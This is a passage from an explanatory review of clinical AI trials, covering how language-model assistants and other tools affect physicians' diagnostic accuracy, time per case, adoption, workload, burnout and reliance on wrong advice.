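That is shorter than the 287 seconds students needed without AI. Students might therefore have saved time by going straight to ChatGPT, but they would have had no answer of their own to compare with its mistaken one in the arthritis case. If the 505 seconds cover only the second round, using ChatGPT itself slowed the work. The paper calls the measure "case completion time", which fits the first reading better.

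The instructions also slowed the students down. They had to paste in a standard request and the full case, and staff made them repeat the step if anything was missing. ChatGPT then returned five diagnoses, each with a likelihood and an explanation to read, and half of the students asked at least one more question. The speed of the software is unlikely to have mattered much, because the slowest system in Kremer and colleagues' comparison took 36 seconds per case and the fastest 20, a gap far too small to account for several minutes.

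Expertise could also be a factor. A physician may recognise a suggested disease and accept or reject it within seconds, while a student may have to read about it first. But the students and physicians worked on different cases with different tools, so comparing the two trials cannot isolate the effect of expertise.

A simpler explanation for the gap in accuracy is that the students received much better advice. ChatGPT-4o was right in 71.6% of the students' sessions, while Prof. Valmed was right in 33.3% of the physicians'. The choice of diseases may explain much of this difference. ChatGPT-4o had scored only 40% in an earlier test on the 60 cases that Kremer and colleagues used, many of which involved rare diseases.

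### The first trials with GPT-4

Researchers had already seen both effects on time with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 50 physicians. All could use conventional resources, and half also had GPT-4. Blinded raters scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnosis, giving marks for plausible alternatives, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps.

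Physicians' median score on written cases was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to +8. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases, yet the physicians gained little from having access to it.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor requests, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. According to the review, the trial tested none of these explanations.

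The physicians took a median of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without. After adjustment, the estimated saving was 82 seconds, with an interval from 195 seconds saved to 31 seconds lost. Physicians who used language models more than once a month appeared to save 140 seconds, and less frequent users 46. Fully qualified specialists and doctors in training appeared to save about the same, 73 and 76 seconds. Familiarity with the software may matter more than seniority, but the groups were small and the intervals for all these estimates include zero.

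The team's second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested physicians on how to manage a patient's care rather than on diagnosis. Ninety-two physicians, nearly three quarters of them fully qualified specialists, took part between November 2023 and April 2024. They worked through up to five cases, and three graders scored their decisions against a rubric.

This time GPT-4 improved scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2), but physicians using it spent about 119 seconds longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review published in 2026. Consistent with a slower pace, the group with GPT-4 finished 176 cases, while the equally large group without it finished 199.

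The review warns against concluding that AI is better at treatment than at diagnosis, because the two trials also differed in the information available, the scoring and the way physicians interacted with the model. One plausible reason for the extra time is that physicians can stop once they find a convincing diagnosis, but can always add another test, risk or follow-up visit to a treatment plan, and GPT-4 readily suggests more. The Norwegian physicians with DigiTeam also wrote fuller care plans without finishing sooner.

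Some of the improvement might come from the extra time itself. Researchers could test this fairly by having physicians without AI spend another two minutes on each case and checking whether their scores also rise.

### AI as first or second opinion

Several members of the same research group then redesigned how physicians and AI worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians the same kind of cases as the 2024 diagnosis trial and used the same scoring. They gave the AI, a version of GPT-4, detailed instructions to analyse each case independently and comment on the physician's reasoning, but did not retrain it.

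In the first-opinion workflow, the physician pasted in the case and saw the AI's analysis, which listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven suggested next steps. The physician then worked out an answer and could ask for a synthesis of the two opinions.

In the second-opinion workflow, the physician answered first, using conventional resources such as Google and UpToDate, a medical reference service. The physician then pasted the case and those answers into the AI. The AI gave its own analysis and then the synthesis, and the physician decided whether to change any answers.

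The synthesis was a table of candidate diagnoses that showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each one, with the evidence for and against it. A physician who had missed a diagnosis would see it there beside the findings that supported it. Unlike Scout, which assembles facts from a patient's record, the AI combined two opinions about a short case.

Physicians averaged 85% when the AI gave the first opinion, 82% when it gave the second, and 75% with conventional resources only. The improvements over conventional resources were 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6), respectively. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used the AI.

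The 75% comes from the second-opinion group's first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's analysis. Their later answers were second attempts, which can be better even without AI. The first-opinion group did not have this advantage, but its answers were still clearly better than the second-opinion group's first answers. The researchers had randomly assigned physicians to the two groups by session.

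The order made little difference to the total score. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3 points higher (interval −1.7 to +7.6), but Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect only differences of at least 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts most likely to affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

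One reason may be that people give more weight to a suggestion they see before forming a view. Another is that the physician's answers influenced the AI, so its second opinion had less to add. In a sample of 29 second-opinion cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 first-opinion cases, where the AI had not seen the physician's answers, the figure was 3%. The AI also failed to display the synthesis in 10% of second-opinion cases.

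Asking the physician to answer first also makes it possible to see what the AI changed. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Without the first answers, the higher average would have hidden those 12 declines.

First-opinion cases took an average of 631 seconds and second-opinion cases 688, but the difference was not significant. Six physicians in the second-opinion group had not followed the instructions in every case. When the researchers excluded them, the group's average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became significant, but they decided on this analysis afterwards. They did not report a separate time for the unaided answers, so the trial does not show whether AI saved or added time overall.

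Everett and colleagues attribute the better results to the redesign, because the AI alone did about as well in the 2024 trial as in theirs, which makes a stronger model an unlikely explanation. But the physicians in their trial were also more familiar with AI. About 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, and a facilitator now began each session with a demonstration. A trial that randomly assigned physicians to the ordinary chat window or the redesigned workflow could separate these effects.

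### A trial with GPT-5

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4 though no longer the latest. Ninety-seven participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult cases that included both text and images. The AI group answered first, then could revise their answers after seeing suggestions that GPT-5 had generated in advance.

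The first diagnosis was correct in 51.5% of cases in the AI group and 33.0% in the other group. At least one of three diagnoses was correct in 57.5% and 37.2% of cases, respectively. Completion time did not differ significantly (p = 0.213), although the AI group had an additional step. Preparing the AI suggestions beforehand probably saved time, since nobody had to write a request or wait for a reply.

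The control group in the kidney trial had no other resources to consult, so the trial compares GPT-5 with unaided memory. In ALLIANCE, ordinary resources raised accuracy by almost 12 points, and Goh and colleagues' control group could also look things up. The 18.5-point gain in the kidney trial might have been smaller if its control group had been able to do the same.

Before seeing the suggestions, the AI group included the correct diagnosis in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the control group. The AI group was somewhat less experienced, which may explain part of the gap, but physicians who know that help is coming may also put less effort into a first attempt. With the suggestions, the AI group scored 32 points higher than on its own first answers and 20 points higher than the control group, which is the fairer comparison.

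The same effect seems unlikely to have lowered the baseline in Everett and colleagues' trial, because their baseline of 75% is close to the 74% that physicians scored on the same cases in 2024, when the control group was not expecting an AI analysis.

GPT-5 alone included the correct diagnosis in 77.1% of cases, almost 20 percentage points more than physicians who had seen its suggestions. Physicians corrected their answer in 85 of the 178 cases where they were initially wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Only one of the 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a physician saw an incorrect suggestion. Rejecting good advice therefore led to far more wrong answers than accepting bad advice, the reverse of what the ALLIANCE researchers found.

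Training may help physicians recognise good advice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite another 2026 trial, in a lower-middle-income country, in which physicians took a course on using AI before diagnosing cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one.

### Time and accuracy across the trials

In the table, a minus sign means less time or lower accuracy with AI. The accuracy figures are in percentage points, but they cannot be ranked by size because some count correct diagnoses and others score the whole line of reasoning.

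| Trial | AI system | Change in time per case | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLIANCE | Prof. Valmed | −112 s | −1.7 on first diagnosis, not significant |
| Roemer and colleagues, students | ChatGPT-4o | +218 s | +45.1 on first diagnosis |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | −82 s, not significant | +2 on reasoning score, not significant |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | GPT-4 | +119 s | +6.5 on decision score |
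| Everett and colleagues, AI first | GPT-4 with special instructions | No comparison without AI | +9.9 on reasoning score |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | GPT-4 with special instructions | No comparison without AI | +6.8 on reasoning score |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | No significant difference | +18.5 on first diagnosis |

No trial found both a clear saving in time and a clear gain in accuracy. The one trial with a clear time saving found no gain in accuracy, and the two in which AI clearly added time also found better decisions. One possible reason is that physicians benefit from good advice only if they take the time to compare it with their own view. The six trials cannot establish this because they differ in almost everything else. The student trial is also one of the strongest examples, and its additional round of work exaggerates the pattern.

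The effect on time may depend just as much on what the AI replaced. In ALLIANCE, the AI replaced searching through other sources, so it could save search time. The students had already completed an ordinary search when they used ChatGPT. In the kidney trial, the control group was not allowed to search, so GPT-5 had no search time to save.

An average across such different uses is not very informative. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled the three studies in their review that allowed a comparison of time. Tasks took an average of 0.4 minutes longer with AI, with an interval from 4.2 minutes shorter to 5.0 minutes longer.

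### Gathering the data

Written cases leave out most of the work that comes before a decision. Everett and colleagues note that physicians normally have to question and examine the patient and choose tests, but their cases treated this work as already done. In the Cogan syndrome case, the description already listed the man's hearing loss and red eyes together. In a real record, the hearing loss might be in a letter from an ear specialist and the red eyes in a general practice note from months earlier. The physician would have to find both and realise that they were related.

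This affects time as well as accuracy. If a rheumatologist spends 15 minutes reading a referral and talking to the patient, then 206 seconds looking up possible diagnoses, the whole process takes about 18.4 minutes. If AI cuts the last step to 94 seconds, that step is 54% shorter, but the total falls by only 10%, to 16.6 minutes. The rheumatologist would also have to type in the findings, unless the AI could read them from the record.

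Tidy cases may also make AI look more accurate than it would be in practice. They resemble the textbooks and exam questions that language models learn from, and contain few irrelevant or contradictory facts. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic. Many of those studies tested models that are now out of date, so the percentage probably understates how well current systems perform. Developers are also building systems that work through complete cases instead of giving single answers. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that Microsoft's latest diagnostic system, which works step by step, was more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex cases. This comparison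 does not measure how well physicians and AI work together.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had physicians gather information by questioning patients, which written cases do not require. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, voiced by a language model that answered only what the physician asked. In about half of the consultations, a separate AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. It could use only what had come up in the conversation, so poor questions from the physician also limited the information it had.

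Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer on average, perhaps because physicians followed up the suggested questions.

The cases were deliberately difficult, the comparison group could not look anything up, and one author works for the company that makes the assistant, so the gain in ordinary practice could well be smaller. The additional time still matters, because an assistant that prompts a physician to gather more information makes the consultation longer, even if the physician then decides faster.

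## Why workload falls with some tools and rises with others

In the Spanish trial, the assistant was on screen throughout the consultation, but in ordinary work clinicians can leave such a tool closed. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Nature Medicine* evaluation of SHAKED, an emergency department system built on several language models. Expert reviewers judged its output clinically appropriate in 99 of 100 samples, yet physicians' use fell from 68% to 30% over four weeks.

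### A tool that physicians stopped opening

SHAKED runs at Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel. It analyses every emergency patient's data in real time and suggests possible diagnoses and treatments, according to ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). Rambam's study registration, *Artificial Intelligence as a Decision Making Tool in Emergency Department*, which probably covers the same system, adds that staff there document care in both Hebrew and English.

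The evaluation covered 1,138 patients in two emergency units running in parallel, one with SHAKED and one without. Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both (p = 0.99). Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the SHAKED unit, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The researchers found no adverse events.

In July 2026 the developers had claimed much larger time savings, telling ynetnews that SHAKED had cut the time to admit patients by an hour and waits for specialists by 25 minutes. Admission time and length of stay are different measures, and the two sets of figures may cover different months. But a comparison with a unit working over the same four weeks is better evidence than a developer's statement.

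Low use alone could make a real benefit hard to detect. If physicians opened SHAKED for half their patients and saved 20 minutes each time, the average stay would fall by 10 minutes, or about 3%. The accuracy figure is also a poor measure of usefulness, because a suggestion can be appropriate without adding to what the physician already knows.

Yesil reports an odds ratio of 0.72 for each additional hour on shift (95% interval 0.62 to 0.83). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A physician who opens SHAKED for 60% of patients has odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each further hour multiplies the odds by 0.72:

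odds after h hours = starting odds × 0.72^h

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

| Hours later | Odds | Share of patients for whom the physician opens SHAKED |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 8 | 0.11 | 10% |

The 60% starting figure is invented, but the example shows how quickly a modest hourly effect builds up. Use drops by only eight percentage points in the first hour because the 28% fall is in the odds of use, not in use itself. The share after eight hours would be 3% using the lower end of the interval instead of 0.72, and 25% using the upper end.

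SHAKED was meant to help tired clinicians, but physicians opened it least at the end of a shift, when they should have wanted it most if it made their work easier. They may have expected that opening and reading it would take more attention than it saved. Whatever the reason, any benefit would go mainly to physicians in the first few hours of a shift, who need it less.

Yesil blames fatigue, but hours worked are not a measure of tiredness. Late in a shift, a physician may have more patients in progress, take on fewer new ones or be preparing to hand over. Hours on shift also can't easily explain the fall over four weeks, since shifts were presumably no longer in the last week than in the first. Fading novelty or repeated experience of correct but unnecessary suggestions would explain that decline better.

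Physicians still used SHAKED for some tasks, and their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98, 1.58 to 5.63). This selective use fits what Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) found when they reviewed 23 studies for *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*. In that review, successful adoption was more consistently associated with integration into the record, a good fit with the workflow and clinicians' involvement than with the algorithm's performance.

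### Twenty-one studies of workload and burnout

How often clinicians open a tool is only indirect evidence of how much work it causes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviews 21 studies that measured workload or burnout with an established questionnaire, covering 2,885 professionals in seven countries. Thirteen studies tested AI scribes, three tested AI that helps to read medical images, and three tested decision-support tools. One tested GPT-4 drafts of replies to patients' messages, and one tested a phone app to reduce nurses' burnout.

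The studies varied too much to combine them all, so Gong and colleagues pooled small sets of studies that measured the same outcome. Each set was meant to cover scribes.

| Outcome | Studies pooled | Effect with AI (95% interval) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2 | −1.29 (−3.64 to 1.07) | – |
| Temporal demand | 2 | −1.46 (−2.81 to −0.11) | – |
| Effort | 2 | −1.29 (−2.16 to −0.42) | – |
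| Documentation time | 2 | −0.24 (−1.10 to 0.61) | – |
| Work exhaustion, scored 0 to 4 | 3 | −0.35 (−0.58 to −0.12) | −1.03 to 0.33 |
| Burnout, odds ratio | 3 | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.86) | 0.06 to 3.82 |

The first four effects are standardised mean differences, the change divided by the standard deviation of the scores. This lets researchers combine studies that used different scales, such as 0–10 and 0–20. If scores had a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100, as in Mazur and colleagues' study, a difference of −1.29 would be a fall of about 19 points. The odds ratio for burnout corresponds to roughly 180 fewer clinicians with burnout per 1,000, for instance a fall from 51% to 33%.

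These effects are large, but the evidence for the workload figures is thin. All three pooled workload estimates come from the same two studies. Both compared clinicians before and after they started using one product, Abridge, and neither had a control group. One enrolled early adopters who had volunteered. The other selected enthusiasts at Sutter Health, which had invested in Abridge.

### Why two studies give such wide intervals

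A pooled estimate has to allow for real differences between studies as well as chance within each one. With only two studies, the sole evidence about how much results vary is the gap between them, and two results can easily lie close together by luck. Gong and colleagues therefore used a cautious method, the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman adjustment, which calculates the interval as:

interval = pooled effect ± t × standard error

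The multiplier t depends on the number of studies. It is 12.71 for two studies, 4.30 for three and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches the familiar 1.96 as the number grows. The pooled effort score has a standard error of about 0.068, so the two methods give:

conventional = −1.29 ± 1.96 × 0.068 = −1.42 to −1.16

cautious = −1.29 ± 12.71 × 0.068 = −2.16 to −0.42

The cautious interval is 6.5 times as wide as the conventional one, although the estimate is the same. Mental demand has the same pooled effect as effort, but its cautious interval includes zero because the size of the effect differed more between the two studies. The conventional interval for mental demand, −1.65 to −0.93, would have looked like firm proof of a benefit. But it treats the variation between studies as known, and two studies are too few to establish it.

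A confidence interval describes the average effect across settings. A hospital deciding whether to buy a scribe needs to know what might happen in its own clinics, and a prediction interval estimates that range:

prediction interval = pooled effect ± t × √(standard error² + variance between studies)

Here t has one degree of freedom fewer, so for three studies it is 12.71. For work exhaustion, the standard error works out at about 0.054 and the estimated variance between studies was zero:

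confidence interval = −0.35 ± 4.30 × 0.054 = −0.58 to −0.12

prediction interval = −0.35 ± 12.71 × 0.054 = −1.03 to 0.33

The prediction interval for exhaustion includes an increase with a scribe. But the three studies agreed closely, so the interval is wide only because there are so few of them, and it is not evidence that scribes have made exhaustion worse anywhere. The interval for burnout runs from almost no burnout to nearly four times the odds, which is too wide to guide any decision.

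The pooled result for exhaustion also contains a mistake. Gong and colleagues state that they pooled only studies of AI scribes and left out the message-drafting study, but the three studies they list for exhaustion include it. The result is therefore not an estimate for scribes alone, though it still has some value because clinicians check and edit drafts from both kinds of tool.

### How certain the evidence is

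Gong and colleagues assessed the evidence with GRADE, a standard system that rates evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers lower the grade for bias, disagreement between studies, imprecise results, evidence that addresses the question only indirectly, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished.

| Tool and outcome | Studies | Results with AI | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
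| AI scribes, workload | 13 | Lower | Moderate |
| AI scribes, burnout | 10 | Lower | Low |
| AI scribes, documentation time | 8 | Shorter | Low |
| Image-reading AI, workload | 3 | Mixed | Very low |
| Decision support, workload | 3 | Mixed | Very low |
| Burnout app for nurses, burnout | 1 | Lower | Low |

The moderate grade for the evidence on scribes and workload seems too high. When Gong and colleagues graded the pooled scales separately, the evidence was moderate only for effort, low for temporal demand and very low for mental demand. They did not lower the overall grade for bias because two randomised trials supported the result. But they judged 9 of the 13 scribe studies to be at serious or critical risk of bias, and there were some concerns about bias in one of the two randomised trials as well.

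The paper's discussion rates the certainty of the evidence for the app as very low in one place and low in another. For image-reading AI and decision support, the certainty is very low, so the true effects could be quite different from those reported, in either direction.

### AI scribes

The UCLA trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), gives the best evidence on scribes because it had a control group. It randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use DAX Copilot, use Nabla or work as usual for two months. Physicians with DAX used it in 33.5% of visits, and those with Nabla used it in 29.5%.

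| Change compared with usual care | DAX Copilot (95% interval) | Nabla (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Four-item task load, 0–400 | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion, 0–4 | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

Task load fell clearly with DAX, but time spent in notes hardly changed. With Nabla, time fell clearly, but the interval for the change in task load just included zero. The two products' intervals overlap too much to rank them, but work with DAX seems to have felt easier without becoming faster, as in the Stanford discharge pilot. Physicians knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their ratings.

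Workload fell less than Gong and colleagues' review suggests. They describe the effects of documentation tools as 14 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, but the 40 appears to be the DAX result from the UCLA trial, which was out of 400. Converted to a 100-point scale, the reductions in that trial were 10 points for DAX and 8 for Nabla. Gong and colleagues cite 10 points as the smallest difference that matters, so these results are close to the threshold.

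Low use may partly explain the small effect. A scribe can reduce work only in visits where the physician turns it on, and the trial's averages include physicians who rarely did. Studies that survey enthusiastic users before and after would find larger effects. The trial's figures are therefore a better guide for a hospital introducing a scribe to everyone, but they may underestimate the benefit for a physician who would use it all day.

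Gong and colleagues describe a second randomised trial, in which 66 primary care practitioners started using Abridge at different, randomly chosen times over 24 weeks. Their combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (0.25 to 0.62), so the UCLA trial is not the only evidence of improved wellbeing.

Results from emergency departments are harder to interpret. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) examined the introduction of the AI scribe Abridge in 14 emergency departments in one American health system. Workload fell by 40.2 points on a 100-point version of three NASA-TLX scales. However, of 329 clinicians, only 25 answered the survey before the introduction and 15 afterwards, and they were mostly different people. Clinicians used the scribe for only 8.6% of notes, so a fall that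 large is hard to attribute to it unless the few who replied were heavy users.

The same study has more reliable data on editing. Kashiouris and colleagues compared each clinician's AI-assisted notes with the same clinician's usual notes. Editing took about the same time, with a median difference of 0.17 minutes (−1.00 to +1.55), but clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note. Timing started only after the AI or the clinician had produced a first draft. Correcting the AI's draft therefore took about as long as revising one's own, and the researchers did not measure the time the scribe might have saved on composing the draft. Typing 722 characters takes 3.6 minutes at 200 characters a minute, though many clinicians dictate.

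### A guideline tool, sepsis alerts and prostate scans

PedsGuide is a decision-support tool from Children's Mercy, a hospital in Kansas City. In *Impact of Mobile Device-Based Clinical Decision Support Tool on Guideline Adherence*, physicians managed simulated cases of infants with fever, using PedsGuide for some and a standard reference text for others. In their review, Gong and colleagues report that the study included 32 physicians and that mental demand was 6.34 with PedsGuide and 11.8 with the text, a 46% reduction. Elsewhere in the review, they state that the tool did not lower mental workload, but that statement contradicts the figures and is probably an error.

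PedsGuide is AI only in a loose sense. Children's Mercy's *PedsGuide App* describes modules that lead the user step by step through guidance drawn from research and expert opinion. The physician follows a fixed guideline, so there is no generated text or machine prediction to check. That may be one reason the tool was easy to use, and it limits what we can learn about language models from the study.

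Workload rose, by contrast, after a paediatric emergency department introduced an AI system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Gong and colleagues report that in a study of 40 clinicians and nurses there, the workload score increased from 43 to 57. They classify the study as a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the department could have contributed.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a similar system, perhaps the same one, and shows how it can add work. When a child's risk score passes a threshold, an alert interrupts the nurse, and clinicians gather to discuss whether the child has sepsis. Only 1,114 of 331,061 visits after the system's introduction involved sepsis, or about one in 300. If an alert caught 80% of the children with sepsis and wrongly flagged 2% of the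 others, then in 10,000 visits it would correctly identify 27 children and raise 199 false alarms. Staff would gather about eight times for every child with sepsis they found.

The extra work may still be worthwhile if patients benefit, but a study of workload alone would miss that benefit. After the tool was introduced, children with sepsis received fluids 16.7 minutes sooner (1.5 to 31.8) and antibiotics about ten minutes sooner, although the difference for antibiotics was of borderline statistical significance. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies of emergency departments in which sepsis alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality (95% interval 9% to 29% lower).

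The third contrasting case is software that marks suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans. The researchers expected only about nine staff to take part, according to the study's registration, University Hospital Bonn's *Effects of an AI-based software on clinical workflow and clinician outcomes*. They observed 91 scan readings, some before the software arrived and some after.

The often-quoted increase in reading time, from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, applies only to highly suspicious scans. Across all scans, total working time rose by less than two minutes, which was not a significant increase. Radiologists reported no clear change in workload. The work may have taken longer without becoming more intense. Harder cases could also account for some of the extra minutes, since there were few radiologists and the scans differed between periods.

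### Replacing a step or adding one

These contrasts suggest a simple explanation. Workload should fall when a tool takes over a step the clinician would otherwise have to do, and rise when it adds something to read, check or answer. Most tools do both, so the net effect depends on the balance:

change in workload = effort of the added steps − effort of the replaced steps

With an AI scribe, the clinician checks a draft instead of writing the note. A sepsis alert requires a response but leaves the nurse's other work in place. The table makes the same comparison for the cases with comparable workload results, including two more from Gong and colleagues.

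| Tool | Step replaced | Step added | Workload | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | Writing the note | Checking and editing a draft | Lower | Yes |
| GPT-4 message drafts | Writing the reply | Checking and editing a draft | 61.3 to 47.3 | Mostly |
| PedsGuide | Consulting a reference text | Following the tool's steps | 11.8 to 6.34 | Yes |
| Transfusion tool | Using a paper protocol | Operating the tool | 64.5 to 57.1 | Yes |
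| Sepsis alert | None obvious | Responding to the alert | 43 to 57 | Yes |
| Prostate MRI software | None obvious | Checking marked areas | No clear change | Partly |

The prostate study only partly fits this explanation, because suspicious scans took longer to read but the radiologists' ratings did not rise. With the message drafts, workload fell by 23% in five weeks, although adoption was only 20%. If physicians used a fifth of the drafts, the writing they avoided seems too little to explain the fall. The unused drafts may have given physicians ideas, or physicians may simply have liked the tool.

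The explanation also accounts poorly for differences between users of the same product. Gong and colleagues describe one scribe study in which some clinicians benefited and others did not, although the scribe replaced the same step for everyone. A slow typist saves more time by not writing, while someone particular about wording may spend the time saved rewriting the draft. The type of tool therefore gives only a first guess at the net effect on workload, which has to be measured for each clinician.

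SHAKED probably belongs with the tools that add a step, since physicians still had to question and examine patients and make up their minds. Their declining use of it is consistent with that but doesn't measure workload. Researchers also need to specify which step a tool replaces before they collect the results, because an explanation chosen afterward can fit any result. For example, a radiology tool that recommends knowledge while trainees write reports reduced their workload, according to Gong and colleagues, who had no figures for it. One could argue that the tool adds text to read or that it replaces a search through textbooks, so the explanation would fit either a rise or a fall in workload.

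Interruptions and lack of choice could explain the difference nearly as well, because they could raise workload even if checking the output took little effort. Clinicians choose to switch on a scribe or open a guideline, whereas a sepsis alert interrupts other work without being requested. Most participants in the scribe studies were also volunteers. But SHAKED suggests that choice is not the whole explanation, because physicians could open it when they liked and still used it less and less.

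An experiment could separate the effects of extra checking and interruptions by giving two groups of staff the same sepsis predictions. One group would receive alerts that interrupt their work, while the other would see the risk score only when they opened the patient's record. If workload rose equally in both groups, the extra checking would be the more likely cause. If it rose only in the group receiving alerts, the interruptions would matter more.

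Design seems to affect how clinicians respond to an added step. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* compares two sepsis systems, the Epic Sepsis Model and TREWS. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts. Johns Hopkins developed TREWS with sustained input from nurses and intensive care specialists, and a trial at several hospitals found lower sepsis mortality. The two systems also differed in their data, targets and support from hospitals. The comparison covers use and patient outcomes, so it doesn't show whether TREWS made less work for clinicians.

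### The effort of checking

Gong and colleagues point out that none of the 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure verification burden, the effort of checking the AI's output. NASA-TLX gives one effort rating for the whole task, so it can't separate checking from other work. Researchers could ask clinicians to rate the checking separately and record which sources they opened. Without such measurements, the idea that workload falls when a tool replaces work and rises when it adds work remains a plausible pattern in a handful of studies.

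None of the five types of tool in the review summarises a patient's existing record, so the scribe results may not apply to data synthesis. Clinicians can check much of a scribe's draft from memory because they took part in the conversation minutes earlier. A clinician reading a summary of a thousand-page record may never have seen the original notes, so checking the summary could take far more effort.

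Scout's lower workload scores in the Duke trial suggest that a system can save clinicians more work in searching than it adds. Whether it does probably depends on whether clinicians read the summary instead of most of the old notes or in addition to them.

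## What happens when the AI is wrong

A clinician who reads an AI system's account instead of the old notes saves effort but adopts any mistakes in it, and high average accuracy can hide those mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources from CORA, a language-model assistant. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

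### The error rate at which the benefit disappears

Overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong and on how clinicians respond to its right and wrong answers. If e is the AI's error rate:

overall accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy when the AI is right + e × accuracy when it is wrong

Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, so e was 12.5%. Physicians' final answers were correct in 577 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right (89.6%) and in 31 of the 92 where it was wrong (33.7%):

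overall accuracy = 0.875 × 89.6 + 0.125 × 33.7 = 82.6%

The benefit disappears when the result falls to the 70.8% that physicians achieved alone:

break-even error rate = (89.6 − 70.8) ÷ (89.6 − 33.7) = 0.34

If physicians kept responding in the same way, CORA would stop helping once it was wrong on about one question in three.

This assumes that physicians alone would still score 70.8% however often the AI failed. But questions that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Before seeing CORA's answers, physicians were right in 73% of the decisions where CORA was right and 52% of those where it was wrong. Right advice added 104 correct answers in 644 decisions, a gain of 16.1 percentage points, and wrong advice removed 17 in 92, a loss of 18.5 points:

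break-even error rate = gain ÷ (gain + loss) = 16.1 ÷ (16.1 + 18.5) = 0.47

The first figure is closer to what would happen with a worse AI on the same questions, and the second to what would happen if more of the questions were hard. Neither is a safety limit, because a missed melanoma and a missed case of acne each count as one error in both.

By 2023, researchers had seen wrong AI advice do more harm than correct advice did good. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) summarises a study in which clinicians from 13 American states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused acute respiratory failure in written cases. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. Standard AI predictions improved it, but predictions from systematically biased models lowered it by more. When the loss exceeds the gain, the second formula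 gives a break-even rate below 50%.

### Flawed advice for trained physicians

Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians who had studied the weaknesses of language models would still follow the models' mistakes. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the output critically.

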